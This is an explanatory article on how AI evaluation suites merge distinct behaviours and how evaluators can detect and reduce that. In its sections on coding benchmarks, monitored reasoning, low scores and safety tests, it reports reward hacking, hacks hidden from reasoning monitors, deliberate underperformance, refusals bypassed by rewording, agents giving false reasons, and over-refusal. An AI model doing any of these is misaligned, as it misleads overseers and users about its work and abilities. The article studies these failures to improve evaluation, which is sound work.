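# How evaluation suites conflate different AI behaviours, and how to detect and reduce it

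## What it means for a suite to treat two behaviours as the same

A behavioural evaluation suite is a collection of tests that an evaluator runs on an AI system to report how the system behaves. The evaluator chooses inputs, runs the system on them, records part of what it does, grades the record and condenses the grades into a result, such as a pass or a percentage. Companies use these suites to compare models and to notice when a change to a product has broken something.

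A system's full behaviour is what it would do on every input it might meet, including inputs nobody tests. An evaluation result captures very little of this. A suite of 100 pass-or-fail tests has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns of passes and failures. If the suite reports only the number passed, there are just 101 possible totals, so many different patterns must produce the same total. Two systems that both score 90 may fail entirely different tests. They may also differ on inputs outside the suite, or in ways the evaluator never recorded.

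Much of this loss is harmless, because any summary leaves out some detail. A suite conflates two behaviours when it gives them the same result even though they differ in a way the evaluation should report.

### The parts of a suite

Terms vary between laboratories, but Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, offers a usable set. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A *trial* is one attempt at a task, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including messages, tool calls (requests the model sends to other software, such as a database lookup) and their results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The transcript and outcome can conflict, as when a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the flight is booked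 but the database holds no reservation.

A *grader* turns some of this into a mark. It may be a short program, a second language model working from a written rubric, or a person, and one task can have several. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-service task with four graders, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and stuck to the policy it had looked up. A program checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another program confirms that the agent called the identity check, the refund tool (for an amount of 100 or less) and the confirmation tool. The fourth enforces a limit of ten turns.

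The evaluator then has to combine the marks, either by requiring every grader to pass, by adding up weighted marks and setting a threshold, or by mixing the two. Under a threshold, an agent that skips the identity check can still pass if politeness carries enough weight. The result also depends on how the evaluator scores repeated trials. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three, and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the same agent can look unreliable or nearly perfect depending on the rule. It therefore makes sense to count all of these parts as the suite: the test inputs, the way the evaluator runs them, what goes into the record, the grader, and the rule that turns grades into a score. Changing any of them may change which behaviours the suite treats as the same.

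### A refund agent

Anthropic's task is too complex to analyse by hand, so the running example is a smaller one. A shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests under a single rule, which is to refund only if the agent has verified the customer's identity and the order is at most 30 days old. An evaluator writes four test cases, one for each combination of the two conditions, and considers five ways the agent might behave. R stands for refund and D for decline.

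| Behaviour | t1: verified, day 10 | t2: verified, day 45 | t3: unverified, day 10 | t4: unverified, day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | R | D | D | D |
| Ignores identity | R | D | R | D |
| Ignores the date | R | R | D | D |
| Declines everything | D | D | D | D |
| Follows the rule but gives customers a false reason for declining | R | D | D | D |

A real agent could behave in endlessly many other ways, but an evaluator can reason about a list of five. The top and bottom rows have the same letters because the table records only the agent's decision, not what it tells the customer.

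### Behaviour classes and refinement

Two behaviours are equivalent under a suite when the suite gives them the same result. This is an equivalence relation: every behaviour is equivalent to itself; if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A; and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. An equivalence relation partitions a set, meaning that it divides the set into non-empty groups so that each member belongs to exactly one. Here the groups are behaviour classes, sets of behaviours that the suite cannot distinguish. The suite's result identifies the class a system's behaviour belongs to, but not which behaviour in that class the system has.

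Allowing small differences in score can easily break the rule that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Suppose an evaluator counts two systems as the same when their scores are within three points of each other. A system that scores 80 then matches one that scores 82, which matches one that scores 84, but 80 and 84 do not match, so the systems can't be divided into separate groups. "The same result" therefore has to mean exactly the same, perhaps after rounding into fixed bands. For systems whose output varies between runs, it has to mean the same probability of each result, because two identical copies will often score differently.

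There are 52 ways to group five behaviours into classes, from one class that holds all five to five classes that hold one each. Each grouping is called a partition, and any suite for the refund agent produces one of the 52. One partition refines another when each of its classes fits inside a class of the other, as the four suits in a pack of cards refine the division into red and black. An evaluator who wants to merge fewer behaviours is looking for a suite whose partition refines the current one.

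*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small example with seven hand-written policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation. Each policy answers logic questions with true, false or unknown. One updates its answer correctly when the facts change, another always keeps its original answer, and a third changes its answer after any edit. Luo and colleagues call two policies observationally equivalent when their recorded responses are identical. If the evaluator records only answers to the original questions, all seven policies fall into one class. Adding a version of each question with a different correct answer splits them into two classes. Adding a version with an irrelevant edit raises the count to three, and adding a second method of reading off the answer raises it to five. Also testing all six ways of assigning the three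 answers to the letters A, B and C puts each of the seven policies in its own class.

Each step in that sequence kept the earlier observations and added new ones, so classes could split but never merge. Classes can merge when a suite averages its test results into one score. For example, suppose one agent passes the first of two tests and another passes both. If the suite gains a third test that only the first agent passes, both agents score two out of three, and the larger suite no longer distinguishes two behaviours that the smaller one did.

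More careful measurement also doesn't help when two behaviours differ only on inputs outside the tested range. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a paper on evaluating models that control robots, shows this with a toy system. The state is a single number, x, which grows by 10% at each step unless a controller pushes back, and the run fails if x reaches 1 or −1. A steady controller always pushes back by 0.6x, so x halves at every step. A part-time controller does the same while x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and otherwise does nothing. If every test starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the two controllers take the same actions and pass through the same states, so every metric computed from those runs is the same for both. If starting points are spread evenly from −0.95 to 0.95, the steady controller always succeeds, while the part-time one succeeds only when it starts between −0.5 and 0.5,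 which is 1/1.9 of cases, or about 53%.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to alignment, roughly whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended. Two hypotheses about a model's alignment can predict identical behaviour throughout an evaluation but different behaviour elsewhere. In that case, even unlimited data from the evaluation would not show which hypothesis is correct.

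### Equal scores, different properties

Two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by listening and looking for values that both sides share, the other by making threats. An evaluation that records only the discount gives both the same mark. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) open *Position* with this example, and argue that AI agents need tests of how they act as well as of what they achieve. Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality for different routes leading to the same end point. The paper gives similar examples with AI agents. Two coding agents make the same unit tests pass, but one has repaired the bug and the other has hard-coded the failing cases. Two customer-service agents earn a "satisfied" rating, one by working through the complaint, the other by immediately giving a full refund.

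The formal statement is short. Let Π be the set of policies under consideration, let M be the metric, which assigns each policy a result, and let φ be a property that the evaluator cares about, such as robustness or the strategy an agent uses. Then M does not identify φ if Π contains two policies, A and B, for which

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B).

M identifies φ exactly when φ has one value throughout each behaviour class, meaning each set of behaviours with the same value of M. A single pair of behaviours with the same M but different φ is therefore enough to show that M does not identify φ. For the negotiators, M is the size of the discount and φ is whether the negotiator makes threats, so two negotiators who get the same discount, only one of whom makes threats, are such a pair. If the list of behaviours is short, an evaluator can check each class on paper.

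Whether a metric identifies a property depends on which policies are in Π. If Π contains every conceivable policy, hardly any metric identifies anything of interest, because someone can always describe an agent that behaves perfectly in the tests and badly everywhere else. If Π contains only two or three policies, this failure may disappear merely because nobody thought of the policy that causes it. So a claim that a suite identifies honesty, for example, is incomplete without a list of the alternatives the evaluator had in mind.

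Cherep and colleagues propose adding a behavioural test, a function of the agent's sequence of actions that takes different values whenever φ differs. They argue that reporting several metrics side by side is not a substitute, because many policies can also share the same list of scores. A list distinguishes policies at least as finely as any single score on it, so this argument applies only where the list still leaves φ undetermined. They also reject the view that only results matter, because the way an agent reaches a result is often the most reliable evidence of what it will do when conditions change. The negotiator example supports this, since threats stop working on the first counterpart who cannot be frightened. Their scenarios are invented, so they show that equal scores can hide such differences but not how often that happens.

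### Harmless merging

Suppose one refund agent writes "Your refund is on its way" and another writes "We have refunded your order". If the evaluation is about who gets a refund, both should receive the same mark, and a suite that separated them would overwhelm its reader with differences in phrasing. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (Shin and Bae, 2016) allows for this. Its basic function takes a test and two programs and returns 1 if the programs differ on that test and 0 if they do not. The paper leaves the meaning of "differ" open because it depends on the setting. For example, 0.3333 is not strictly equal to 1/3, but in some settings a tester will want to count them as the same.

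The false reason in the bottom row of the refund table also looks like a matter of wording. Merging that agent with the honest one is harmless if the report is meant to show whether the shop pays the right refunds, but it is conflation if the report is meant to show whether the agent deals honestly with customers. Someone therefore has to write down what the report should show before anyone can judge how well a suite separates behaviours.

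Conflation can hide good conduct as well as bad. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the user than the test allowed for. The test scored this as a failure, just as it would score an agent that couldn't do the task at all.

### Ideas from software testing

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models, because most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try. They usually sort the inputs into *input classes*, each a set of inputs that the tester assumes the program handles alike, and test one input from each. A form field for the month then needs three tests: a number below 1, a number from 1 to 12, and a number above 12. *Functional Criteria*, a chapter of a software testing textbook, states the premise that a program either succeeds on every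 input in a class or fails on all of them. For the refund agent, an order 10 days old stands in for every order up to 30 days old.

Testers call this technique equivalence partitioning, which is easy to confuse with sorting behaviours into classes. It groups inputs, based on an assumption the tester makes before running any tests. A behaviour class is a group of behaviours, where each behaviour covers a system's responses to every input. The suite determines these classes, even if nobody has thought about them. A wrong assumption about inputs can produce a bad behaviour class. For example, an agent that refunds verified customers up to day 40 breaks the shop's rule, but it acts correctly on day 10 and day 45. On the four test cases, it falls into the same class as an agent that follows the rule.

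A *coverage criterion* is a rule that lists what the tests must exercise. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys dozens of them. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement in the program, and branch coverage requires them to take every transfer of control, such as both arms of an "if". Testers can use the percentage covered to measure how thorough the tests are, and stop when it reaches a target. The list can come from the program's code or from its specification. A language model's behaviour isn't written as readable branches of code, so for an AI agent the natural source is the specification, such as its requirements or the permissions it holds. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the percentage does not depend on whether the outputs were correct.

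A *mutant* is a copy of the system with one known change. The tester runs the suite on the original and on the mutant. If the results differ, the suite has killed the mutant; if not, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding equivalent mutants, which behave like the original on every input. Deleting the identity condition from a rule-following refund agent would produce the agent that ignores identity. Zhu and colleagues observe that when a large share of mutants survive, the tests give no more reason to trust the original than any of the survivors. The survivors are members of the original's behaviour class, so planting mutants is a way to find out what else that class contains. The suite is right to group some survivors with the original. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) describes neutral mutants, which behave differently from the original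 but still meet its specification, as a refund agent with a reworded message would.

A test suite's *adequacy* is whether its tests are good enough. Early theorists hoped for a criterion under which passing the tests would imply that the program had no errors, but no computable criterion could meet their conditions. Later definitions are weaker and make adequacy relative to a set of alternatives. In one definition, which Zhu and colleagues take from 1982 work by Budd and Angluin, a test set is adequate for a neighbourhood of programs around the original if every other program in the neighbourhood gives a different output from the original on at least one test. Ordinary mutation adequacy, which requires the suite to kill every mutant, works the same way. *Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Prioritization Techniques* (2017) defines a stricter standard, distinguishing adequacy, under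 which the tests must also tell the mutants apart from one another. Any suite that meets this standard also meets the ordinary one. The stricter standard matters when a report has to identify the fault. A suite may fail both the agent that ignores identity and the agent that ignores the date, but if it reports only "fail", the shop still does not know which check to repair.

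## Finding the stage at which the difference is lost

When a suite reports only "fail" for two different faults, the first job is to find out where the difference was lost. The transcripts may still contain the evidence that separates the faults, in which case an evaluator can fix the problem in an afternoon by reporting more detail. If the tests never produced that evidence, the evaluator needs new tests.

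### Six stages

An evaluation can lose a difference between two systems at six points:

1. Inputs: the evaluator never sends the inputs on which the systems act differently.
2. Runs: the systems differ only some of the time, and the evaluator runs each test too few times to notice.
3. Record: the difference shows up during a run, but in a part that the evaluator does not keep or does not pass to the grader.
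4. Grade: the grader receives the difference but has no separate label for it.
5. Average: the labels differ from test to test but add up to the same total.
6. Threshold: the totals differ but fall on the same side of the pass mark.

Each stage receives only the output of the previous stage. Suppose r(A) is the record that system A produces on the chosen inputs, and g is the grader. If r(A) = r(B), then g(r(A)) = g(r(B)), whatever g is, and the same holds for any average or threshold that the evaluator computes from the grades. Later stages can therefore merge behaviour classes but not split them. For systems whose output varies from run to run, the argument applies to the probability of each possible record.

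A better grader cannot recover a difference between two behaviours that is missing from the record, and no statistical analysis of the grades can recover a difference that the grader had no label for. Fixing an early stage can also fail to keep the behaviours separate, because a later stage may merge them again.

Differences lost at a late stage take the least work to recover. If averaging hid the difference, the evaluator can go back to the individual grades. If the grader missed it, the evaluator can grade the stored transcripts again. If it was never recorded, the evaluator usually has to run the tests again, and if the inputs didn't bring it out, the evaluator has to write new ones.

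### The refund agent, stage by stage

The shop's agent should refund only verified customers whose orders are at most 30 days old. Suppose the evaluator uses an end-state check, which ignores the conversation and looks up whether the shop's database holds a refund when the run ends. The table shows how different versions of the suite group the five behaviours.

| What the suite reports | Behaviour classes | Number |
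|---|---|---|
| Refund or no refund on t1 and t2 | follows the rule, ignores identity, gives a false reason / ignores the date / declines everything | 3 |
| The same, with t3 added | follows the rule, gives a false reason / ignores identity / ignores the date / declines everything | 4 |
| The same, with t4 added | no change | 4 |
| All four cases, plus the reason the agent gives | each behaviour on its own | 5 |
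| Mean pass rate over the four end-state checks | follows the rule, gives a false reason (100%) / the other three (75%) | 2 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 75% | all five together | 1 |

With only t1 and t2, every customer is verified, so ignoring identity never causes an agent to fail. Adding t3, an unverified customer with a recent order, exposes the fault. The fourth case separates none of these five behaviours, but it would catch an agent that pays out when both requirements hold or both fail.

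The agent that gives a false reason leaves the database in the same state as the agent that follows the rule, so more cases of this kind would not separate them. They will stay in the same class until the evaluator records the reason each agent gives.

Averaging then hides most of the differences that the four cases revealed. The agent that ignores identity fails t3, the agent that ignores the date fails t2, and the agent that declines everything fails t1. Each fails one case in four, so all three have a mean of 75%, although two of them give money away and the third never pays anyone. If the evaluator also records the agents' reasons and fails any case in which the agent gives a false one, the dishonest agent drops to 25%, because it lies whenever it declines. The mean then separates the agents into three classes, but the three agents at 75% are still in the same class.

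### Inputs the suite never sends

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used coding benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real issues in open-source Python projects. The AI system writes a patch, which is a code change meant to resolve the issue, and the benchmark runs tests on the patched program. The patch is itself a piece of software, and the tests supply its inputs. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue themselves.

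In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took patches from three coding tools, kept those that had passed the benchmark, and ran the projects' other existing test files, which the benchmark had not run. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed.

The projects' own tests have gaps too. For each passing patch, the researchers showed a language model the patch and the developers' own fix, and asked for a test that one would pass and the other fail. They obtained such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of these patches was for a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates whenever a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI tool's patch skipped the check when evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but the library then accepted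 points that did have imaginary coordinates, such as the one the new test tried to create.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 of them (28.6%) to be certainly incorrect. Extrapolating from that sample, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' reported success rates by slightly more than six percentage points.

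### Too few runs

Consider a refund agent that checks identity nine times out of ten. On t3 it will probably decline, as it should, so a single run will most likely put it in the same class as an agent that always checks. Ten runs still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing the lapse. The evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Running a test several times does not show how consistently a model answers each question if the evaluator reports only the average. Suppose two models each answer two questions six times. The steady model gets the first question right every time and the second wrong every time, while the erratic model gets each question right three times. Both have an accuracy of 50%. Suppose the evaluator then draws four of the six answers to each question at random. For the steady model, the chance that all four are right is 100% on the first question and 0% on the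 second, a mean of 50%. For the erratic model, it is 0% on both, because only three of its answers to each question are right. If only one of the four has to be right, the steady model still gets 50%, but the erratic model gets 100%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied these measures to 18 recent models. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants. The tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them, are easy for people. Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 right answers in total, averaged 85.8%.

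Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that failed 3% of the time on every prompt, independently, would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than this, which means their failures are concentrated on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right. A single-try score merges these two kinds of failure, although the difference matters a great deal to someone planning to retry failed requests.

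The gaps between models also change with the measure. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers have to be right. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed while they were building the benchmark.

Chance can also make two similar systems look different. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), which announced a review of 445 benchmarks, reports that only 16% of the reviewed studies used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point gap between scores, or a match, is due to the models or to chance.

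### A record that leaves something out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of reward hacking. This is when a model in training finds a shortcut that earns a high mark without doing the task as intended. A model that plans a shortcut will often mention it. But if the evaluator counts only the mentions, a model that takes no shortcuts and a model that takes them silently both score zero.

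Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the model's written reasoning was visible to the training process and so under pressure from it. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the submitted solutions that indicate hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

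If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. The mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, which supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. However, this compares only two runs, and the count of silent hacks depends on how easily a hack can be detected from the solution itself.

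The difference between the honest and the silent model was in their solutions. Analysts found it because they had kept the solutions and compared them with the reasoning. If they had stored only the reasoning, or only a count of suspicious words, they could not have recovered the difference later.

### A grader with too few labels

A model that does not know the answer to a factual question can admit it or make something up. Scoring by accuracy treats both as "not correct". SimpleQA, a factual question-answering benchmark from OpenAI, has a third label, "not attempted", and this makes it possible to see what a grader with two labels would hide. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on it:

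| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

The two models have nearly the same accuracy, with the older one, o4-mini, slightly ahead. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets about three in four wrong. The newer model leaves about half of the questions unanswered, and when it does answer, it is right 46% of the time (22 out of 48), compared with 24% for o4-mini. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, the newer model would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51.

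Because SimpleQA's grader keeps the three labels apart, anyone with the individual grades can work out these figures without running the models again. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* used the labels to show that its o1-mini and o1-preview models declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. If a benchmark marks answers only as right or wrong, someone would have to grade the answers again to get the same figures.

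Too few labels can also hide competence. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a logic puzzle that requires the answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong receives the same mark as one that cannot solve it. Coding benchmarks can have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to validate one specific change, so these tests can be too strict for general use. A valid solution that uses a different approach may then receive the same failing mark as a broken one.

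### Averages and pass marks

Kelly and colleagues also break their results down by type of task, which shows that an overall score can hide differences between models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are almost level overall, getting all 16 answers right in 68.9% and 67.6% of families. But the Gemini model leads by 93.3% to 85.3% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, while the Claude model leads by 55.7% to 47.9% on vision tasks. The categories are small, with margins of error of roughly 7 to 14 points either way, so this contrast may be partly chance. Even so, a company choosing a model to read photographs of receipts would want to see the vision figures as well as the overall score.

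A pass mark discards more information. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines whether software projects would accept AI-written code patches. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing who or what had written each one. To measure how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

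The maintainers also gave reasons for rejecting patches. Some did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark's tests had given all of these the same "pass".

Replacing the tests with the maintainers' yes-or-no decision does not solve the problem, because that decision groups patches that fail the tests with working patches rejected only for their code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch hardly rose. But many attempts moved from failing the tests to working code whose only fault was its quality, and 60 of the newer model's patches passed the tests, compared with 51 of the older model's. The maintainers' decisions alone would have shown almost none of this improvement.

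Where the threshold for acceptance is set can matter as much as what is being judged. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches outright, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. METR takes this as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly a matter of taste. Unlike human contributors, the AI systems had only one attempt and no feedback, so their rejection rate does not show that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

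### What a low score can mean

A model may score low on a test of ability for at least three reasons: it cannot do the task, it can but refuses, or it deliberately gives worse answers than it could. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, these call for different responses. Inability is reassuring, refusal is reassuring only as long as nobody finds a way around it, and deliberate underperformance means the score understates the danger.

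Kelly and colleagues show how refusals alone can affect a ranking, even on harmless questions. Their grader returns only yes or no, and they count a refusal as a failure because no model should refuse such simple tasks, in their view. They also recorded why each response ended, so they could separate the refusals afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs. Since one refusal causes a whole family of prompts to fail, this lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%. That drop accounts for most of its deficit against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5.

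Other failures had nothing to do with ability or willingness. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its output length limit in 2% of runs, usually after very long reasoning. In another group of 132 failures, models made mistakes in carrying out a simple procedure on text, and in 42 of these the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. The grade is the same as for a model that had no idea how to proceed, but the difference is visible in the response.

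Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than refusal, because a refusal is visible in the transcript, while a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. Google's safety report covers deliberate underperformance in a separate section of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a model hides its ability consistently enough, reading more transcripts or adding more labels may not reveal it.

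### Tracing a loss

The quickest way to locate a loss is to start in the middle of the chain, with the raw transcripts. Take two systems that have the same score but that someone suspects of behaving differently, and compare what they did on the same inputs. If the transcripts differ in a way that the evaluation should report, the inputs and runs have done their job, and the fault is in the recording, the grading or the averaging (or in the pass mark, if there is one). If the transcripts agree, the evaluator should look to the inputs. Three pairs of refund agents show how this works:

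| Pair with the same mean score | Full transcripts | Refund decisions, case by case | Where the difference disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores identity; ignores the date | differ | differ on t2 and t3 | averaging |
| Follows the rule; gives a false reason | differ | agree | recording |
| Follows the rule; refunds verified customers up to day 40 | agree | agree | inputs |

When the transcripts differ, the evaluator checks, in order, whether the grader received the part of the run that contains the difference, whether it gave the two runs different labels, and whether the averages differ. The difference is lost at the first stage where the two systems look identical. For the false-reason agent, this is the step from the conversation to the database entry, so a more detailed rubric for the database check would not help.

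The differences that matter here are those the evaluation should report, such as a skipped identity check or a false reason, rather than differences in phrasing. It also helps to compare several runs of one system before comparing two systems. If two agents each skip the identity check in one run out of ten, a single pair of their transcripts could easily differ by chance.

Sometimes the difference is lost inside the grader, and the evaluator has to go through the same stages again there. If two coding agents submit visibly different patches to SWE-bench Verified and both pass, the difference is lost in grading. This grader runs tests on the patches, and it may have no test on which the two behave differently. In that case, giving it more labels would not distinguish the patches.

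If the transcripts agree, the first thing to check is whether they are complete, since a tool may have changed a file or a database without this appearing in the messages. The next step is to repeat the existing tests, which takes less work than writing new ones and may reveal a difference that appears only occasionally. If the two systems still match, any remaining difference must be on inputs that the suite does not contain. For example, a test on day 35 will expose the agent that pays out until day 40, but more runs on days 10 and 45 will not.

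## Listing the behaviours to tell apart and checking the design on paper

An evaluator will write a test for day 35 only after thinking of the agent that pays out until day 40. Comparing transcripts has the same weakness, because it starts from two systems that someone already suspects of differing. An evaluator can do this thinking before running any model by listing the behaviours the suite should tell apart, writing down what each would produce on every test, and looking for collisions, which are pairs of behaviours that differ in the property of interest but produce the same observations. A collision means the design needs another observation. If there are none, the evaluator can look for a smaller set of tests that still separates every pair.

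### Sources for the list

The specification is a good place to start, because each requirement suggests one behaviour that meets it and at least one that ignores it. Deleting each condition of the refund rule in turn produced the agent that ignores identity and the agent that ignores the date. *BMMS* (2026) applies this idea to whole policy documents. It records the exact wording of each obligation and generates four prompts for it: a direct request, a request embedded in a scenario, a boundary case and one that pressures the model. These prompts suggest different ways to break the same rule, since a model may obey it when asked directly but break it under pressure.

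Incident records can reveal behaviours that people are unlikely to deduce from the rule. For example, if the shop once paid a customer twice because they repeated the request after losing the connection, the list should include "pays again when asked again".

Another source is the system card, a document in which an AI company describes how a model behaved in testing and how it should behave in use. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a method that treats the statements in system cards as a specification. The team applied it to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, looking at self-harm, violence and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers judged 56 of them to be claims about the model. Only 29 of the 56 could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal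 behaviour or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat.

The researchers then took 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and checked which claims each request could provide evidence about. They found at least one suitable request for 17 of the 29 claims and none for the other 12, even though the requests came from the same three subject areas. A benchmark can therefore contain many questions on a topic and still not test what the developer said about it.

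Each claim also determines what would count as evidence against it. Complying with a harmful request contradicts a claim that the model refuses such requests, but it is consistent with one system card's statement that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. The researchers judged that refusal was the right thing to check for only 11 of the 29 claims.

A model that refuses harmful requests only in the benchmark's wording, and complies when someone rephrases them, can look like one that refuses harmful requests in general. Moshood and colleagues tested two models, and both refused more than 95% of the 97 original requests. The researchers then sent each model 1,836 rewordings. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original and seemed to comply with a rewording. The researchers confirmed only 19 of these, but those 19 contradicted six of the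 nine refusal claims the benchmark covered.

### Cheap impostors

Some behaviours belong on almost every list because they are simple and can score well without the property the suite is meant to measure. Examples are refusing everything, giving the same answer every time, changing the answer after any edit, and doing nothing.

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The grader checks only that the database has not changed, so an agent that never looks anything up also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks,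 and it recommends that benchmarks report the scores of such trivial agents. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use online services, reports one such score. An agent that sends one fixed reply and uses no tools passes none of its 397 validation tasks.

A safety test that contains only harmful requests has a similar problem, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones that sound risky, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings). Adding harmless requests to the test separates a careful model from one that refuses indiscriminately.

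A short program can also score as well as a language model. ComtradeBench tests whether agents can download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading models each scored 97.5 on it, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The software around the model made the important decisions, such as when to retry. The grader checked only the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, so invented records got the same mark as correct ones. After the researchers left the decisions to the model and graded the records against the true ones, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored between 0 and 0.974. Neither change was enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues now recommend trying simple scripted rules, such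 as "always retry" and "always skip", before running any models.

Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, ran this kind of check on a suite for agents that look for faults in a bank's credit models. The bank's ordinary software already reports some of the faults. The check used five scripted policies, one ideal and four flawed. Of the flawed policies, one repeated what the software had reported, one escalated every case, one reported harmless differences as faults, and one accepted whatever the developers had written. All four got four of six cases right and found three of five faults, so neither headline measure distinguished them. Separate counts of new faults found, unnecessary actions, false alarms and false statements accepted did distinguish them.

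An impostor isn't always the worse system. Cherep and colleagues describe research on walking robots in which a fixed rhythm that ignored the robot's sensors was competitive with trained controllers on the usual benchmarks. Sensor noise made the trained controllers much worse, but the fixed rhythm kept working. The benchmark score did not show this difference, which matters to anyone choosing a controller for a robot with unreliable sensors.

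### Checking the table for collisions

When there are no collisions, the property is identifiable from the observations. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of behaviours, the property is identifiable if and only if some rule always determines it correctly.

To prove this, suppose two behaviours differ in the property but give the same observations. Any rule that uses only the observations gives the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about at least one. If no such pair exists, all behaviours that give the same observations share a value of the property, so the evaluator can look up that value and always be right.

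For the refund agent, suppose the property is "follows the rule and is honest with customers". Only the first of the five behaviours has this property, so there are four pairs to separate. For each test case, the evaluator can record whether the agent pays and whether it gives a false reason for declining. Assume that the agent that declines everything says only that it cannot help, and that the dishonest agent lies every time it declines.

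| Compared with the agent that follows the rule | Observations that differ |
|---|---|
| Ignores identity | decision on t3 |
| Ignores the date | decision on t2 |
| Declines everything | decision on t1 |
| Gives a false reason | reason on t2, t3 or t4 |

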